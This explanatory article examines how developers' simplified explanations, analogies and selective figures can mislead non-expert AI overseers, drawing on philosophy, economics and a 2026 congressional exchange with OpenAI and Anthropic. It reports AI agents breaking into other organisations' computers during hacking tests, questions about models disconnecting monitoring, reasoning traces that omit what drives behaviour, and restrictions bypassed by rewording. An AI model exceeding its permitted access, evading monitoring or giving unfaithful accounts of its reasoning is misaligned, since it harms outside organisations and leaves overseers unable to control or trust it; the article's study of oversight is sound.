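# How simplified explanations from developers can mislead non-expert AI overseers

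## Who oversees AI without being an expert, and why do they need simple explanations?

A lay overseer is someone who has authority over an AI system but lacks the technical knowledge to check the developer's account of it. Most legislators are lay overseers, as are many agency officials, judges, jurors, and auditors trained in accountancy or law. Their decisions affect whether a company may release a system, what it must disclose, and who pays when the system does harm. They rely on someone else to describe the system to them, and very often that person works for the company that built it.

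A description of an AI system for a non-expert overseer has to be simple. It may rely on an analogy, a single figure, or a borrowed word such as "guardrail" for a restriction on what the system will do. The overseer then has to act on the description without knowing what it left out.

### The people and what they see

Legislators write the rules and question companies through committees. They learn about AI from testimony, private briefings, letters and the press, so some of their information comes from companies they may later have to regulate. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on the dangers of their own new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Josh Brecheen, the Oklahoma Republican who chairs that committee's oversight subcommittee, called a hearing on the subject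 an "exploratory exercise for so many of us that are not experts" (Axios, *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*). Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, ended a letter to OpenAI by saying they looked forward to working with industry to understand the limits of guardrails.

Agency officials apply the rules, and some have strong powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). In the United States, a group of state attorneys general demanded in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that the company preserve its records on the safety of its testing, including any internal complaints, and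 warned of court penalties if it did not. Preserving records falls far short of handing them over, but it makes it possible to do so later.

Auditors decide whether a company's practice meets a standard, using the documents and systems the engagement gives them access to. An auditor from a non-technical profession can confirm that a safety test took place and that the right person signed it off, but will find it much harder to judge whether the test measures what the company thinks it measures. The role may grow. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) described a bipartisan House bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits by auditors the Commerce Department accredits.

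Judges rule on the law and decide which evidence and experts a jury may hear, while jurors decide the disputed facts. In American civil cases, each side can force the other to produce documents before trial. Most other lay overseers have no comparable way to get documents. But jurors see only the documents that the lawyers choose to present and the judge admits, and they may not do their own research.

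Unlike a developer, all these people lack both the knowledge to interpret the system and access to it. Gaining one does not give them the other. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The institute's specialists had the knowledge to interpret the model but no access to it. A juror with a box of engineering records in evidence has access to the records but lacks the knowledge to interpret them.

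### How a language model works

Most of the systems in dispute are language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Given "The capital of Australia is", a model might, for example, put 95 per cent on "Canberra", 2 per cent on "Sydney" and spread the rest over tens of thousands of other pieces. The software picks one piece, usually at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. A page of prose takes several hundred repetitions.

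The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and nobody sets them by hand. They start out random. During training, a computer runs the model on passages from an enormous collection of text, compares the predicted probabilities with the piece that came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that piece more probable. It repeats this over trillions of pieces. Later rounds of training reward answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check, such as a test of whether code runs correctly.

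An AI agent is a model of this kind run in a loop. Other software carries out the commands in the model's text (open this page, run this program) and adds the results to the text for the next round. A program that predicts words can therefore break into a computer by writing the commands to do it.

The engineers who build such a model know the full training procedure and can print out every weight. But they cannot tell from the weights how the model will behave in a situation nobody has tried, because the weights were produced by training, not written as rules. Researchers can match some patterns inside a model to recognizable concepts and trace parts of some computations. For the rest, developers rely on tests, which sample behaviour under conditions that may differ from those of real use. Asking the model for its reasons is of limited help, since its answer is more text produced by the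 same process. So even a developer with no wish to mislead anyone, who knows far more than the overseer, describes its product partly by inference.

### The letters of August 2026

An exchange between members of Congress and two companies shows how much an overseer can depend on the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers during tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download and might have held the answers to the test. Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organizations. On 10 August, a group of House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California wrote to both chief executives. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the industry was then working largely without new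 federal standards and that bills in Congress had not advanced.

Casar (2026) and 28 colleagues asked OpenAI to answer 23 numbered questions by 24 August and to publish its logs, the machine records of what the agents did. They requested a timeline and asked whether anyone had been monitoring the agents, whether the models had ever disconnected the monitoring, and what task and scoring OpenAI had given them. They also asked how the company had classified the models under its own safety policy, how often in the past year a model had acted outside its permitted bounds, and, in the last question, what OpenAI still did not know.

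Some of the facts were available from other sources. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI acknowledged its part, and Britain's AI Security Institute had reported on incidents in its own tests. But OpenAI held the records needed to answer most of the questions. Even the wording of the questions relied on the company's account. Casar and colleagues asked when "the agent" began the test and reached the internet, because they had understood from OpenAI's disclosures that one agent did the hacking. According to reports published in late August, there were roughly 1,200 agents, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Nothing in the correspondence establishes that OpenAI knew this in July, but the members had based their questions on the only account they had, and it was wrong about the number of agents.

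In the letter to Anthropic, which is more relevant to the knowledge gap, Casar (2026) and 21 of the same colleagues asked 17 questions. The sixteenth concerns how to explain a model's behavior. Anthropic had classed its incidents as failures of operation and of the surrounding software because the models had believed the internet connection was simulated. It did not class them as alignment failures, which would mean that the models' own aims had diverged from what their makers intended. If the models really were mistaken about where they were, a better-sealed test environment should prevent a repeat. But if they were inclined to explain away evidence that stood between them and the goal, sealing one environment would do little to prevent incidents in the next.

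The published support for Anthropic's reading appeared to be the reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked. The members pointed out that Anthropic's own researchers had found that such reasoning often omits what actually drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had examined the models' internal activity or re-run the tests under different circumstances, and if not, "what makes a transcript-only inference strong enough to carry the classification?" Whoever drafted that knew the research literature, so good staff or outside advisers can evidently close much of the gap in knowledge, although the gap in access remained.

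The members also could not force an answer. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained that members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. The members therefore sent a third letter, to Speaker Mike Johnson, asking for hearings at which the chief executives would answer under oath and the public could also hear from independent experts. According to Gizmodo's *House Democrats Want Tech CEOs to Testify Under Oath*, Johnson could not issue subpoenas either, because that power lies with committees.

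Anthropic replied on 24 August and OpenAI on 31 August, but neither supplied the logs. OpenAI referred the members to its own technical report, a conference talk and reports by outsiders. It also told them that its engineers were building automated shutdown. Constantin reported that, for the time being, an alert paged staff, who paused the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

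Casar called both replies insufficient and set a new deadline of 15 September. The letter to OpenAI (Casar, 2026) listed what was still missing, including the number of times its models had reached the internet without permission and the reported cases of disconnected monitoring, which no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied. Anthropic had said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incidents, which Casar (2026) called "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" without the logs. The criticism is fair, because the assurance may well be true but an overseer in Casar's position can't tell. But a company can have decent reasons not to publish the logs of a cyberattack, which may contain working attack methods and other people's data. Those reasons are much weaker against sharing the logs confidentially, but the August letters had asked for publication.

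Senator Richard Blumenthal's office announced a separate demand to OpenAI on 9 September in *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), after reporting by The New York Times. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 more sets of questions, due on 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had by then learned from the press that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of the newest models in testing, months before the attack. The August letter had asked whether anyone had given such a warning, and the members wrote that OpenAI's reply had not mentioned it. Also on 29 October, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the Hugging Face attack. This is encouraging if it holds up, but it is another result from a test OpenAI ran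 on its own records.

The correspondence brought out some facts and commitments, but much of what the members learned came from outside investigators, employees and reporters.

### Why someone has to simplify

Even if the companies had released everything, a member of Congress would still have needed someone to explain what was in the logs. Anthropic's review of its past tests covered 141,006 runs. The outside investigators of the OpenAI incident were professionals from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. By Casar's account, they had six days of supervised access to part of the material, used AI to help analyse it, and warned that they could not rule out errors in that analysis. Even the full logs are only a summary, because the complete account of why an agent took a given step is the arithmetic on its weights, which a committee could not interpret.

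Critics of AI companies also choose what to leave out when they simplify. Much of the press called the July incidents "escapes", and Senator Chris Murphy wrote that the news of OpenAI's should "scare the hell out of everyone". Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* recorded that editorial writers at The Washington Post objected to the word. The August letters suggest that both sides had a case. OpenAI's models reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown security flaw, and "escape" is a reasonable short word for that. In Anthropic's three incidents, the test environment was already connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm running the tests. A legislator who hears "escape" for both will expect stronger containment to be the remedy for both, and will overlook the misunderstanding that left Anthropic's models with internet access.

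A faithful simplification leaves out or alters detail but leads the listener to nearly the same predictions and decisions as the full account would. Strategic framing can sound the same to the listener, but its choice of words, analogy or figures moves the listener's decision in the speaker's favour, whether or not each statement is true.

Researchers have studied listeners in this position in a few basic arrangements. In a consultancy, a non-expert questions one expert, whom the experimenter has assigned to defend either the right or the wrong answer. In a debate, two experts defend opposing answers, and a non-expert, the debate judge, picks between them. Courts have a much older arrangement, in which an expert witness gives a judge or jury a specialist's opinion on matters outside ordinary knowledge, and the other side may answer with an opposing expert. The August letters come closest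 to a consultancy, except that the company chose its own side. The hearing that the members wanted, with executives and independent experts before the same committee, would have been closer to a debate. In each arrangement, the person who decides knows less than the people who explain, and must somehow tell whether a simplification keeps what matters or steers the decision.

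## What separates a faithful simplification from a misleading one?

Scientists often work with descriptions they know to be false. *True Enough*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Catherine Elgin, gives the example of astronomers who calculate the planets' motions as if each planet were a single point. The planets are so far apart that their size hardly affects their orbits, so the answer is close enough. The same description would be useless to an engineer choosing a landing site on Mars. So an explanation isn't misleading just because it simplifies, or even because it says something false.

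### Useful falsehoods

Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that some inaccuracies are useful because they reveal patterns that the full detail would hide. One of her examples is the gas law pV = nRT, in which pressure times volume equals the amount of gas times its temperature times a constant. The law leaves out the forces between molecules, but it predicts well at low pressure, where those forces are slight. Physicists also have the virial equation, which they can make as precise as they like by adding terms. Elgin thinks that presenting the full equation where the gas law would do could mislead, because the audience will assume that the extra terms matter.

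Another philosopher, Michael Strevens, considers a distortion harmless when the thing the scientist wants to explain does not depend on the distorted detail. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes him calling the details that idealized models distort "explanatory irrelevancies". For example, a physicist may treat real gas molecules as perfect spheres, although they are not, because their exact shape makes no difference to how pressure varies with volume.

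Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, ties the condition more closely to the purpose of the description. Biologists often assume that a population is infinitely large. This removes genetic drift, the chance changes in how common a gene is, which are stronger in small populations. The assumption is safe for a biologist studying what natural selection did to a trait, but not for one studying what drift did, because it removes the effect being studied. Potochnik accepts an assumption if its departure from the truth is insignificant, given the assumption's role in the account and the account's purpose. She is also more permissive than Strevens, since she would let a biologist studying selection ignore drift even where it had some effect on the trait, as long as it did not swamp the effect of selection.

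That permission seems reasonable among scientists, who generally choose their own idealizations and know them to be false. A lay overseer receives the idealization from somebody else, often without being told that it is one. Elgin gives the example of diagrams of the Earth's orbit, which usually draw a long ellipse to show that the orbit is an ellipse at all, though the real one is very nearly a circle. Students who know the convention learn something true, but those who take the drawing as a likeness will think that the Earth gets much closer to the sun at some times of year, and may well explain summer that way.

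Strevens's condition also assumes that someone can separate the accurate parts of a model from the distorted parts and confirm that the distorted parts make no difference to the explanation. *Models Don’t Decompose That Way* argues that many of the best scientific models cannot be separated like this. If that is true of scientific models, it is probably true of a two-sentence description of a language model. A legislator who checks each sentence of a developer's statement could therefore find them all true and still end up with a false picture of the system. She would do better to ask what the whole statement leads her to expect.

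### What listeners carry over from an analogy

Many simple explanations of AI rely on an analogy, which explains an unfamiliar target by its likeness to a familiar source. The philosopher Mary Hesse analysed how scientists use them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates her terms with the comparison of a gas to a crowd of billiard balls. The positive analogy is what source and target share: balls and molecules both have mass. The negative analogy is what they do not share, such as colour. The neutral analogy is whatever nobody has yet been able to place on either side. (The terms themselves are older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) credits them to John Maynard Keynes.)

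Scientists value the neutral part because it gives them something to test. Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits, worked well for hydrogen. When physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron, the neutral analogies turned out to be negative, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A lay overseer is in a worse position than those physicists, because nearly everything beyond the developer's explicit point is neutral to her and she has no laboratory to test it in. The developer may already know whether many of those features are positive or negative.

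The word "guardrail" compares a restriction on an AI system to a barrier on a road. Both keep most ordinary traffic within bounds, which is the positive analogy. But a road barrier is made of steel and works in much the same way whoever is driving, while restrictions on a language model are partly tendencies produced by training, and people have often got round them by rewording a request. A legislator needs to know whether the restrictions hold against someone who is trying to get past them, and the word "guardrail" suggests that they do, even though nobody has told her so.

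In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposes that a listener first matches objects in the source of an analogy with objects in the target, then carries over the relations between the objects but not their individual attributes. People who are told that an atom is like the solar system match the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets. They conclude that the electrons revolve around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

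Listeners don't carry over every relation, however. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but only "more massive" carries over to the nucleus. According to Gentner, this is because mass belongs to a system with attraction, distance and motion, in which changing one thing changes the others, while heat is not part of that system. She calls this preference for connected systems systematicity, and it favours causes in particular. For example, someone who is told that heat is like water, to explain why a house cools in winter, is more likely to carry over the fact that water flows out of a punctured vessel than the fact that the vessel has a lid, because the first fact includes a cause and an effect.

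In Gentner's account, the listener draws these inferences from the structure of the comparison alone, and judging whether they are true is a separate step. According to *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), the inferences should be consistent with the comparison, should not contradict what the listener already knows about the target, and, if she has a goal, should be relevant to it. The second check is the weak one for a lay overseer, because she may know too little about language models to notice that an inference is wrong.

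An overseer may remember an inference she drew from a developer's analogy as something the developer told her. Blanchette and Dunbar (2002) ran four experiments, reported in *Representational Change and Analogy*, in which people read a description of a topic (the target) and then of something it could be compared to (the source). Participants later had to identify which sentences from a list had appeared in the target description. Those who had read the source wrongly recognized sentences that followed from the analogy but had not been in the description. Reading times suggested that they had drawn the inferences while reading the source. Day and Gentner (2007) found that people used an earlier example to interpret a later one with a similar structure, and reported no awareness of doing so.

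These were memory tests on short texts, and a committee hearing has transcripts and staff to correct the members' recollections. Still, they suggest that a legislator and a witness could honestly disagree about what the witness said. The legislator might remember hearing that the system could not leave the road, when the transcript shows that the witness only said "guardrail".

### How true statements mislead

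The same thing can happen without an analogy. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how speakers communicate more than they literally say. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which means giving as much information as they need and no more, saying what he has grounds to believe, keeping to the point, and being clear. When the words alone would fall short of that, listeners infer whatever would make up the difference, which Grice called an implicature. In his best-known example, a teacher's reference for a student applying for a philosophy post mentions only excellent English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, although the teacher never writes that.

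Suppose a developer tells a committee that every model goes through a safety review before release. The members will assume that a model can fail the review, since otherwise there would be little point in mentioning it. The statement is still true if no reviewer can stop a release. The developer can also say later, "I never said that the review was binding," because a speaker can deny what a sentence only suggests, but not what it literally says, without contradiction.

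An explanation can mislead by leaving things out, but Elgin's worry about the virial equation suggests that it can also mislead by including too much. She draws on Grice's maxim against saying more than the purpose requires, and observes that anyone who offers a piece of information implies that it deserves attention. If a company discloses the results of fifty tests when only two bear on the committee's question, it hides nothing but implies that all fifty matter, and a lay reader is poorly equipped to tell which two are relevant.

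The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading someone with a true statement is not in general morally better than lying, though many people feel that it is. She imagines a dying woman who asks a visitor whether her son is well. The visitor saw him yesterday, happy and healthy, but knows that he has since been killed. Saying "He's fine" would be a lie. The visitor could truthfully say "I saw him yesterday and he was happy and healthy", but the woman would be left with the same false belief. Saul finds it hard to see how the visitor behaves any better by choosing the true sentence, though she thinks the choice can reveal something about the speaker's character.

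A listener who draws her own conclusion arguably shares responsibility for it when the two sides are equals, such as two companies negotiating with their lawyers present. That argument is much weaker when the listener could not have known that something was left out, which is the normal position of a lay overseer. Legal rules on literally true statements vary, and some are far more forgiving than others.

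### A working definition

If true statements can mislead and false ones can inform, an overseer needs a test that does not depend on whether each sentence is true. The definition below is original to this reference, though its parts are familiar.

The error in a simplified explanation can be measured for a specific decision the overseer has to make. Across the cases that decision covers, we compare what she expects the system to do after hearing the explanation with what it does. Each difference is a miss, weighted by the harm that would result if she acted on it. Let F be the total weight of the misses that make the developer's preferred decision look better, and A the total weight of those that make it look worse. The size of the error is then F + A, and its lean in the developer's favour is F − A.

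A simplification is faithful if F + A is small, or at least not much larger than it would be after a full account, since even a full account of a language model would leave surprises, including for its engineers. A simplification is misleading if F + A is large. If F is also much larger than A, most of the misses favor the speaker, and the explanation has the effect of strategic framing.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) also focuses on decisions, evaluating AI explanations by how much they could improve a person's decision. It applies this measure to two earlier studies in which an AI helped people classify texts. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when they were trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews, but most kinds added little to what people could do on their own when judging the sentiment of a text. So the value of an explanation depends on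 the task and on what the listener already knows.

Researchers in that field often use "faithful" differently, to mean that an explanation matches the causal workings inside the model. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which deals with explaining how an AI identifies fake reviews, describes a problem with requiring this match. Explanations that follow the internal workings can seem opaque or arbitrary to users, while readable ones may be only loosely connected to what the model did. The definition above doesn't require a match with the mechanism, so a readable explanation counts as faithful if it predicts well, but not if it merely satisfies people.

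### The benefit-claims screener

An invented example shows how the definition works. A benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. A program scores every claim and flags suspicious ones for an investigator. It flags 60 of the fraudulent claims and 100 honest ones. A legislative committee has to decide whether the office can stop its manual checks and rely on the program.

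The developer tells the committee that the program is "right on 97.6% of claims". This is true, since out of 10,000 claims it handles 60 frauds and 9,700 honest claims correctly. The figure doesn't show that the program missed 140 of the 200 frauds. A program that never flagged anything would score slightly higher, at 98%, because it would be right on all 9,800 honest claims.

A member who takes the figure at face value will probably apply it to frauds and honest claims alike. She will expect the program to catch about 195 of the 200 frauds and to flag about 235 honest claims by mistake. Suppose that a missed fraud costs the office $5,000 and a wrongly flagged claim costs $200 in delay and staff time. Her estimate of frauds caught is 135 too high, an error worth $675,000 in the developer's favour. Her estimate of wrongful flags is also 135 too high, an error worth $27,000 against the developer.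 The two counts are equal because the overall error rate she heard was correct, so the bias appears only when the errors are weighted by cost. The net error is $648,000 in the developer's favour.

Suppose the developer had instead said, "Think of it as a watchman who tries a few doors." This describes the mechanism falsely, because the program examines every claim. But a member who hears it will expect most frauds to get through and few honest people to have trouble. Say she guesses that the program will catch 50 frauds and flag 50 honest claims.

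| | Frauds caught (of 200) | Honest claims flagged (of 9,800) | Cost of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program does | 60 | 100 | none |
| Expected after "right on 97.6% of claims" | 195 | 235 | $702,000 |
| Expected after "a watchman who tries a few doors" | 50 | 50 | $60,000 |

The false description does less than a tenth as much harm as the true one, and most of its error is unfavorable to the developer. The guesses are invented, though, and another member might imagine a busier watchman. With a real system, someone would have to ask listeners what they expected, as some experimenters have done.

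The watchman analogy is faithful only for this decision, though. Suppose the committee next asks whether running the program every month would eventually catch nearly all the frauds. How the watchman chooses his doors was irrelevant to the first question, but it is the difference-maker for this one. If he picks doors at random and has a 30% chance of finding any given burglar on one night, he will miss that burglar twelve nights in a row only 1.4% of the time. A member reasoning from the analogy would therefore expect about 3 of the 200 frauds to survive a year of monthly checks. But if the program gives an unchanged claim the same score every time, it will miss the same 140 frauds every month.

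Critics of the program can also mislead with true figures. "Most of the people it accuses are innocent" is correct, since 100 of the 160 flagged claims are honest. But a member who concludes that an honest claimant runs a serious risk of being flagged, perhaps 1 in 10, will expect 980 wrongful flags instead of 100. At $200 per flag, that is a $176,000 error in favor of scrapping the program. The word "accuses" is also misleading if a flag only means that an investigator takes a second look.

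A faithful simplification can still be short. The sentence "It catches 3 frauds in 10, and for every 3 it catches, it flags 5 honest claims" would have given the committee nearly everything it needed.

The definition depends heavily on the costs. Suppose a wrongful flag costs $5,000, because the claimant loses a month's rent money, and the average fraud is worth only $200. The 97.6% figure then errs against the developer by the same $648,000, because it exaggerates the number of honest people flagged. An overseer should decide on the costs and the range of cases before she hears the explanation, preferably without the developer's help. Otherwise the developer can influence her judgment by choosing them, just as it can by choosing how to word the explanation.

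### Error, slant and intent

The 97.6% figure could have reached the committee in several ways. An engineer might have made an honest error, quoting the figure because his software prints it, just as he would have quoted an unflattering one. A sales team might have tried various figures over the years and kept the one customers liked, without asking why they liked it. That process favors flattering figures even if nobody means to deceive. Or a manager might have known both the 97.6% figure and the share of frauds caught, 30%, and left out the second on purpose.

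The committee members come away with the same expectations whatever the sales team's motive, and they can test those expectations. They can write down what they think the program does, then ask for the counts or have somebody run it on a sample of old claims whose outcome the office already knows. Establishing the motive would take drafts, internal messages and testimony, and even then the sales team might be unable to say why it preferred one figure to another. Judging the explanation by its effect also lets the committee demand a better one without accusing anyone, which makes it easier to ask early.

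Repeated tests give some indirect evidence about motive. Suppose ten separate statements by one company each contain a serious error, and all ten errors favor the company. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024, so random error is a poor explanation. But unintentional bias could produce the same pattern as deliberate bias, so the count cannot distinguish between them.

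Motive still matters, partly because different motives need different remedies. A rule that every developer must report frauds caught and honest claims flagged would correct the engineer and probably the sales team, but the manager would comply and look for another figure the rule did not cover. Motive also affects how far an overseer can trust the statements she cannot test, which made up most of the statements in the letters of August 2026. A developer who made an honest mistake about one checkable figure may be reliable about the rest, but one who deliberately concealed a figure has given her a reason to doubt everything else he says. And if the committee punishes the engineer as severely as the manager, other engineers will learn to send technical documentation instead of simple explanations.

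## Why would a developer's explanation lean its own way, even without a lie?

A developer and an overseer can agree about most things and still want slightly different decisions. Both may want dangerous systems kept off the market, while the developer would always like somewhat more freedom than the overseer would grant if she knew everything he knows. Economists have shown that how much a listener can learn from a speaker like this depends on whether she can check what he says and whether she knows what he wants.

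### When talk is cheap

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the case in which an informed speaker sends a message that the listener can't check, and the listener then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call this message cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by sending it.

Suppose a regulator has to decide how many people may use a new AI system in its first month, from none to a million. The right number, by her own standards, depends on how safe the system is. The developer knows that number, but she considers every number in the range equally likely. He wants her to allow 50,000 more than the right number, whatever it is, and she knows this. If a million users counts as 1, his bias is 0.05. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the number she allows and the number that person wanted.

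If the overseer believed exact figures, a developer who knew that the right number was 400,000 would say 450,000. If she subtracted 50,000 to correct for this, he would say 500,000. She therefore can't believe any exact figure, but rougher statements can be believable. Suppose he can choose among three words, and both of them understand what range each word stands for. She then allows the middle of the range for the word he chooses.

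| Message | Range of the right number | Regulator allows |
|---|---|---|
| "Small" | 0 to 133,000 | 67,000 |
| "Medium" | 133,000 to 467,000 | 300,000 |
| "Large" | 467,000 to 1,000,000 | 733,000 |

A developer who knows that the right number is 133,000 would like 183,000. Saying "small" would get him 67,000 and saying "medium" would get him 300,000. Both are about 117,000 away from what he wants, so he gains nothing by exaggerating. He prefers "small" if the right number is any lower, and "medium" if it is a little higher. The same holds at 467,000. Self-interest therefore leads him to tell the truth, but only in vague terms.

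A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains why the ranges have to widen. If two neighbouring ranges were equally long, a developer at the boundary would be midway between the two decisions and would pick the higher one, because he leans upwards. The higher decision therefore has to be far enough above what he wants that he no longer prefers it. The midpoint between the decisions must rise by the bias, so the higher decision must rise by twice the bias and the top of its range by four times the bias. That is 0.2 here, so each range is 0.2 longer than the one below it. With three ranges, these additions take up 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 of the scale, and dividing the remaining 0.4 by three gives a shortest range of 0.133. Four ranges would not fit, because the additions alone would come to 1.2, more than the whole scale.

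The number of believable messages falls quickly as the developer's and regulator's interests diverge. According to *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), four messages require a bias below 1/24, three a bias below 1/12, and two a bias below 1/4. With a larger bias, the regulator learns nothing from the developer.

Even a small bias leaves the regulator with large errors. The developer in the example wants only 50,000 more users than she does, but her typical (root-mean-square) error is about 126,000, compared with 289,000 if he had told her nothing. His most favorable report, "large", is also the vaguest, since it covers more than half the scale.

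Her decisions do not lean his way, though, because she allows for his bias and her errors in each direction balance. His bias only makes his message vaguer. Her decisions are typically about 136,000 away from the one he wants. If he could prove the right number to her, the distance would be 50,000.

The lean appears when the listener doesn't know about the bias or forgets it. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the speaker's part in this game. The models mostly announced the true value plus their bias, rather than a vague range. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of their reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. People in earlier laboratory studies also often revealed more than the theory predicts. A regulator who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true value, but one who takes "450,000" at face value will allow 50,000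 users too many every time.

### What silence should mean

A developer can prove some things, for example by handing over a test result that an auditor can confirm. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a theory of this case in 1981. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with their theories, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose five developers have systems that score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a safety test, where 5 is the safest. Each knows its score and may publish it or keep quiet. If the overseer assumes that a silent developer is average, a 3, then those with 4 and 5 will publish. The silent ones now average 2, so the developer with 3 publishes too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes. Only the developer with 1 is still silent, so the overseer can infer its score. Economists call this unravelling.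 If it worked reliably, overseers would hardly need disclosure rules.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied disclosure in a laboratory game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough when information was withheld. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld.

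In the example, an overseer who keeps reading silence as a 3 will overrate the worst developer by two points and the next worst by one, even though nobody has told her anything false. Even if she is fairly suspicious and guesses 2.2, both will stay silent and she will overrate them.

A lay overseer may also not notice that a figure has been left out. The committee that heard "right on 97.6% of claims" could become suspicious only if a member knew that the share of frauds caught was a separate figure. Casar and his colleagues did know what to ask for, and noticed when OpenAI's reply left out how often its models had reached the internet without permission. A company can justify withholding logs by saying they contain attack methods, but that reason doesn't apply to a count. OpenAI might not have counted, which Casar and his colleagues would also want to know, or its lawyers might have advised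 it to say little while it faced scrutiny from state attorneys general. So the omission is some evidence that the number is bad, though weaker evidence than in the five-developer example.

### Same facts, different story

Sometimes the overseer has all the facts and the developer influences only how she interprets them. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory (*Using Models to Persuade*, 2021), a persuader offers a "model", a story that connects known facts to a prediction and can be an analogy or metaphor. The listener adopts whichever model she is offered that makes the facts most probable, given what she believed beforehand.

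In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who assumes a constant chance of success will estimate the sixth company's chance at 57%. If the entrepreneur persuades her that things changed after the second failure, she will estimate it at 80%. The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that failed two safety tests and then passed three, and an analogy can persuade an overseer that something changed after the second test. The developer might compare the system to a learner driver who stalled twice and then learned to avoid it, while a critic might compare it to a student who failed twice and then obtained the exam papers in advance.

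| Story | Probability of this record | Chance of passing a new, unseen test |
|---|---|---|
| The system has had the same pass rate throughout | 1.7% | 57% |
| Learner driver: only the last three tests count | 8.3% | 80% |
| Student with the exam papers: only the first two count | 33% | 25% |

These figures assume that, before the tests, every pass rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. The probability of two failures in a row is then 1/3, and of three passes in a row 1/4. Under the learner-driver story, the probability of all five results is the product of the two, 1/12, or 8.3%. Under the exam story, the three passes are certain, so the probability is 1/3. If a single constant pass rate applied to all five tests, the probability would be only 1/60.

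So the learner-driver story fits five times better than the constant rate, even if the rate was in fact constant. The critic's story that the system saw the tests fits better still, though nobody has produced any evidence for it. Both speakers chose their story after seeing the record. If the developer could say only that the system had improved at some point, with the four possible turning points equally likely, the probability of the record would drop to 3.8%, and his story would fit only 2.3 times better than the constant rate. The listener in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory makes no such correction. She also cannot think up stories of her own. That assumption underestimates investors but is about right for a legislator trying to interpret a language model's test record.

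The theory puts a limit on persuasion. Nobody could convince a basketball fan that a player is the next LeBron James because he made one free throw, since players make free throws all the time. A story that fits the facts very well makes them unsurprising, and unsurprising facts give the listener little reason to change her mind. More data may not protect her, however, because a longer record gives the persuader more points at which to claim that everything changed. The theory also predicts that a persuader does better with private messages tailored to each listener than with one public message, which gives committees a reason to prefer open hearings to private briefings, whatever the company's motives.

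In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested several of these ideas. Participants acting as investors saw ten years of successes and failures at an invented company and knew it had changed its chief executive once. They estimated the company's chance of success under the new chief executive. An adviser sent each investor a story consisting of the year of the change and the success rates before and after it. Some advisers earned more if the investor was optimistic, some if the investor was pessimistic, and some if the investor was accurate. Investors didn't know which kind of adviser they had.

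Barron and Fries describe a company whose chief executive changed in year 6 and whose true success rate afterwards was 50%. An adviser who wants investors to be optimistic could move the change to year 3, claim a 72% success rate since then, and lower the old chief executive's rate to 33% so that the story still fits the record. Advisers did adjust their explanations this way, and investors found stories more persuasive when they fitted the record better. The stories worked even when investors knew the adviser had no more information than they did. When investors had to choose between an adviser's story and the true one, they chose the adviser's 49% of the time.

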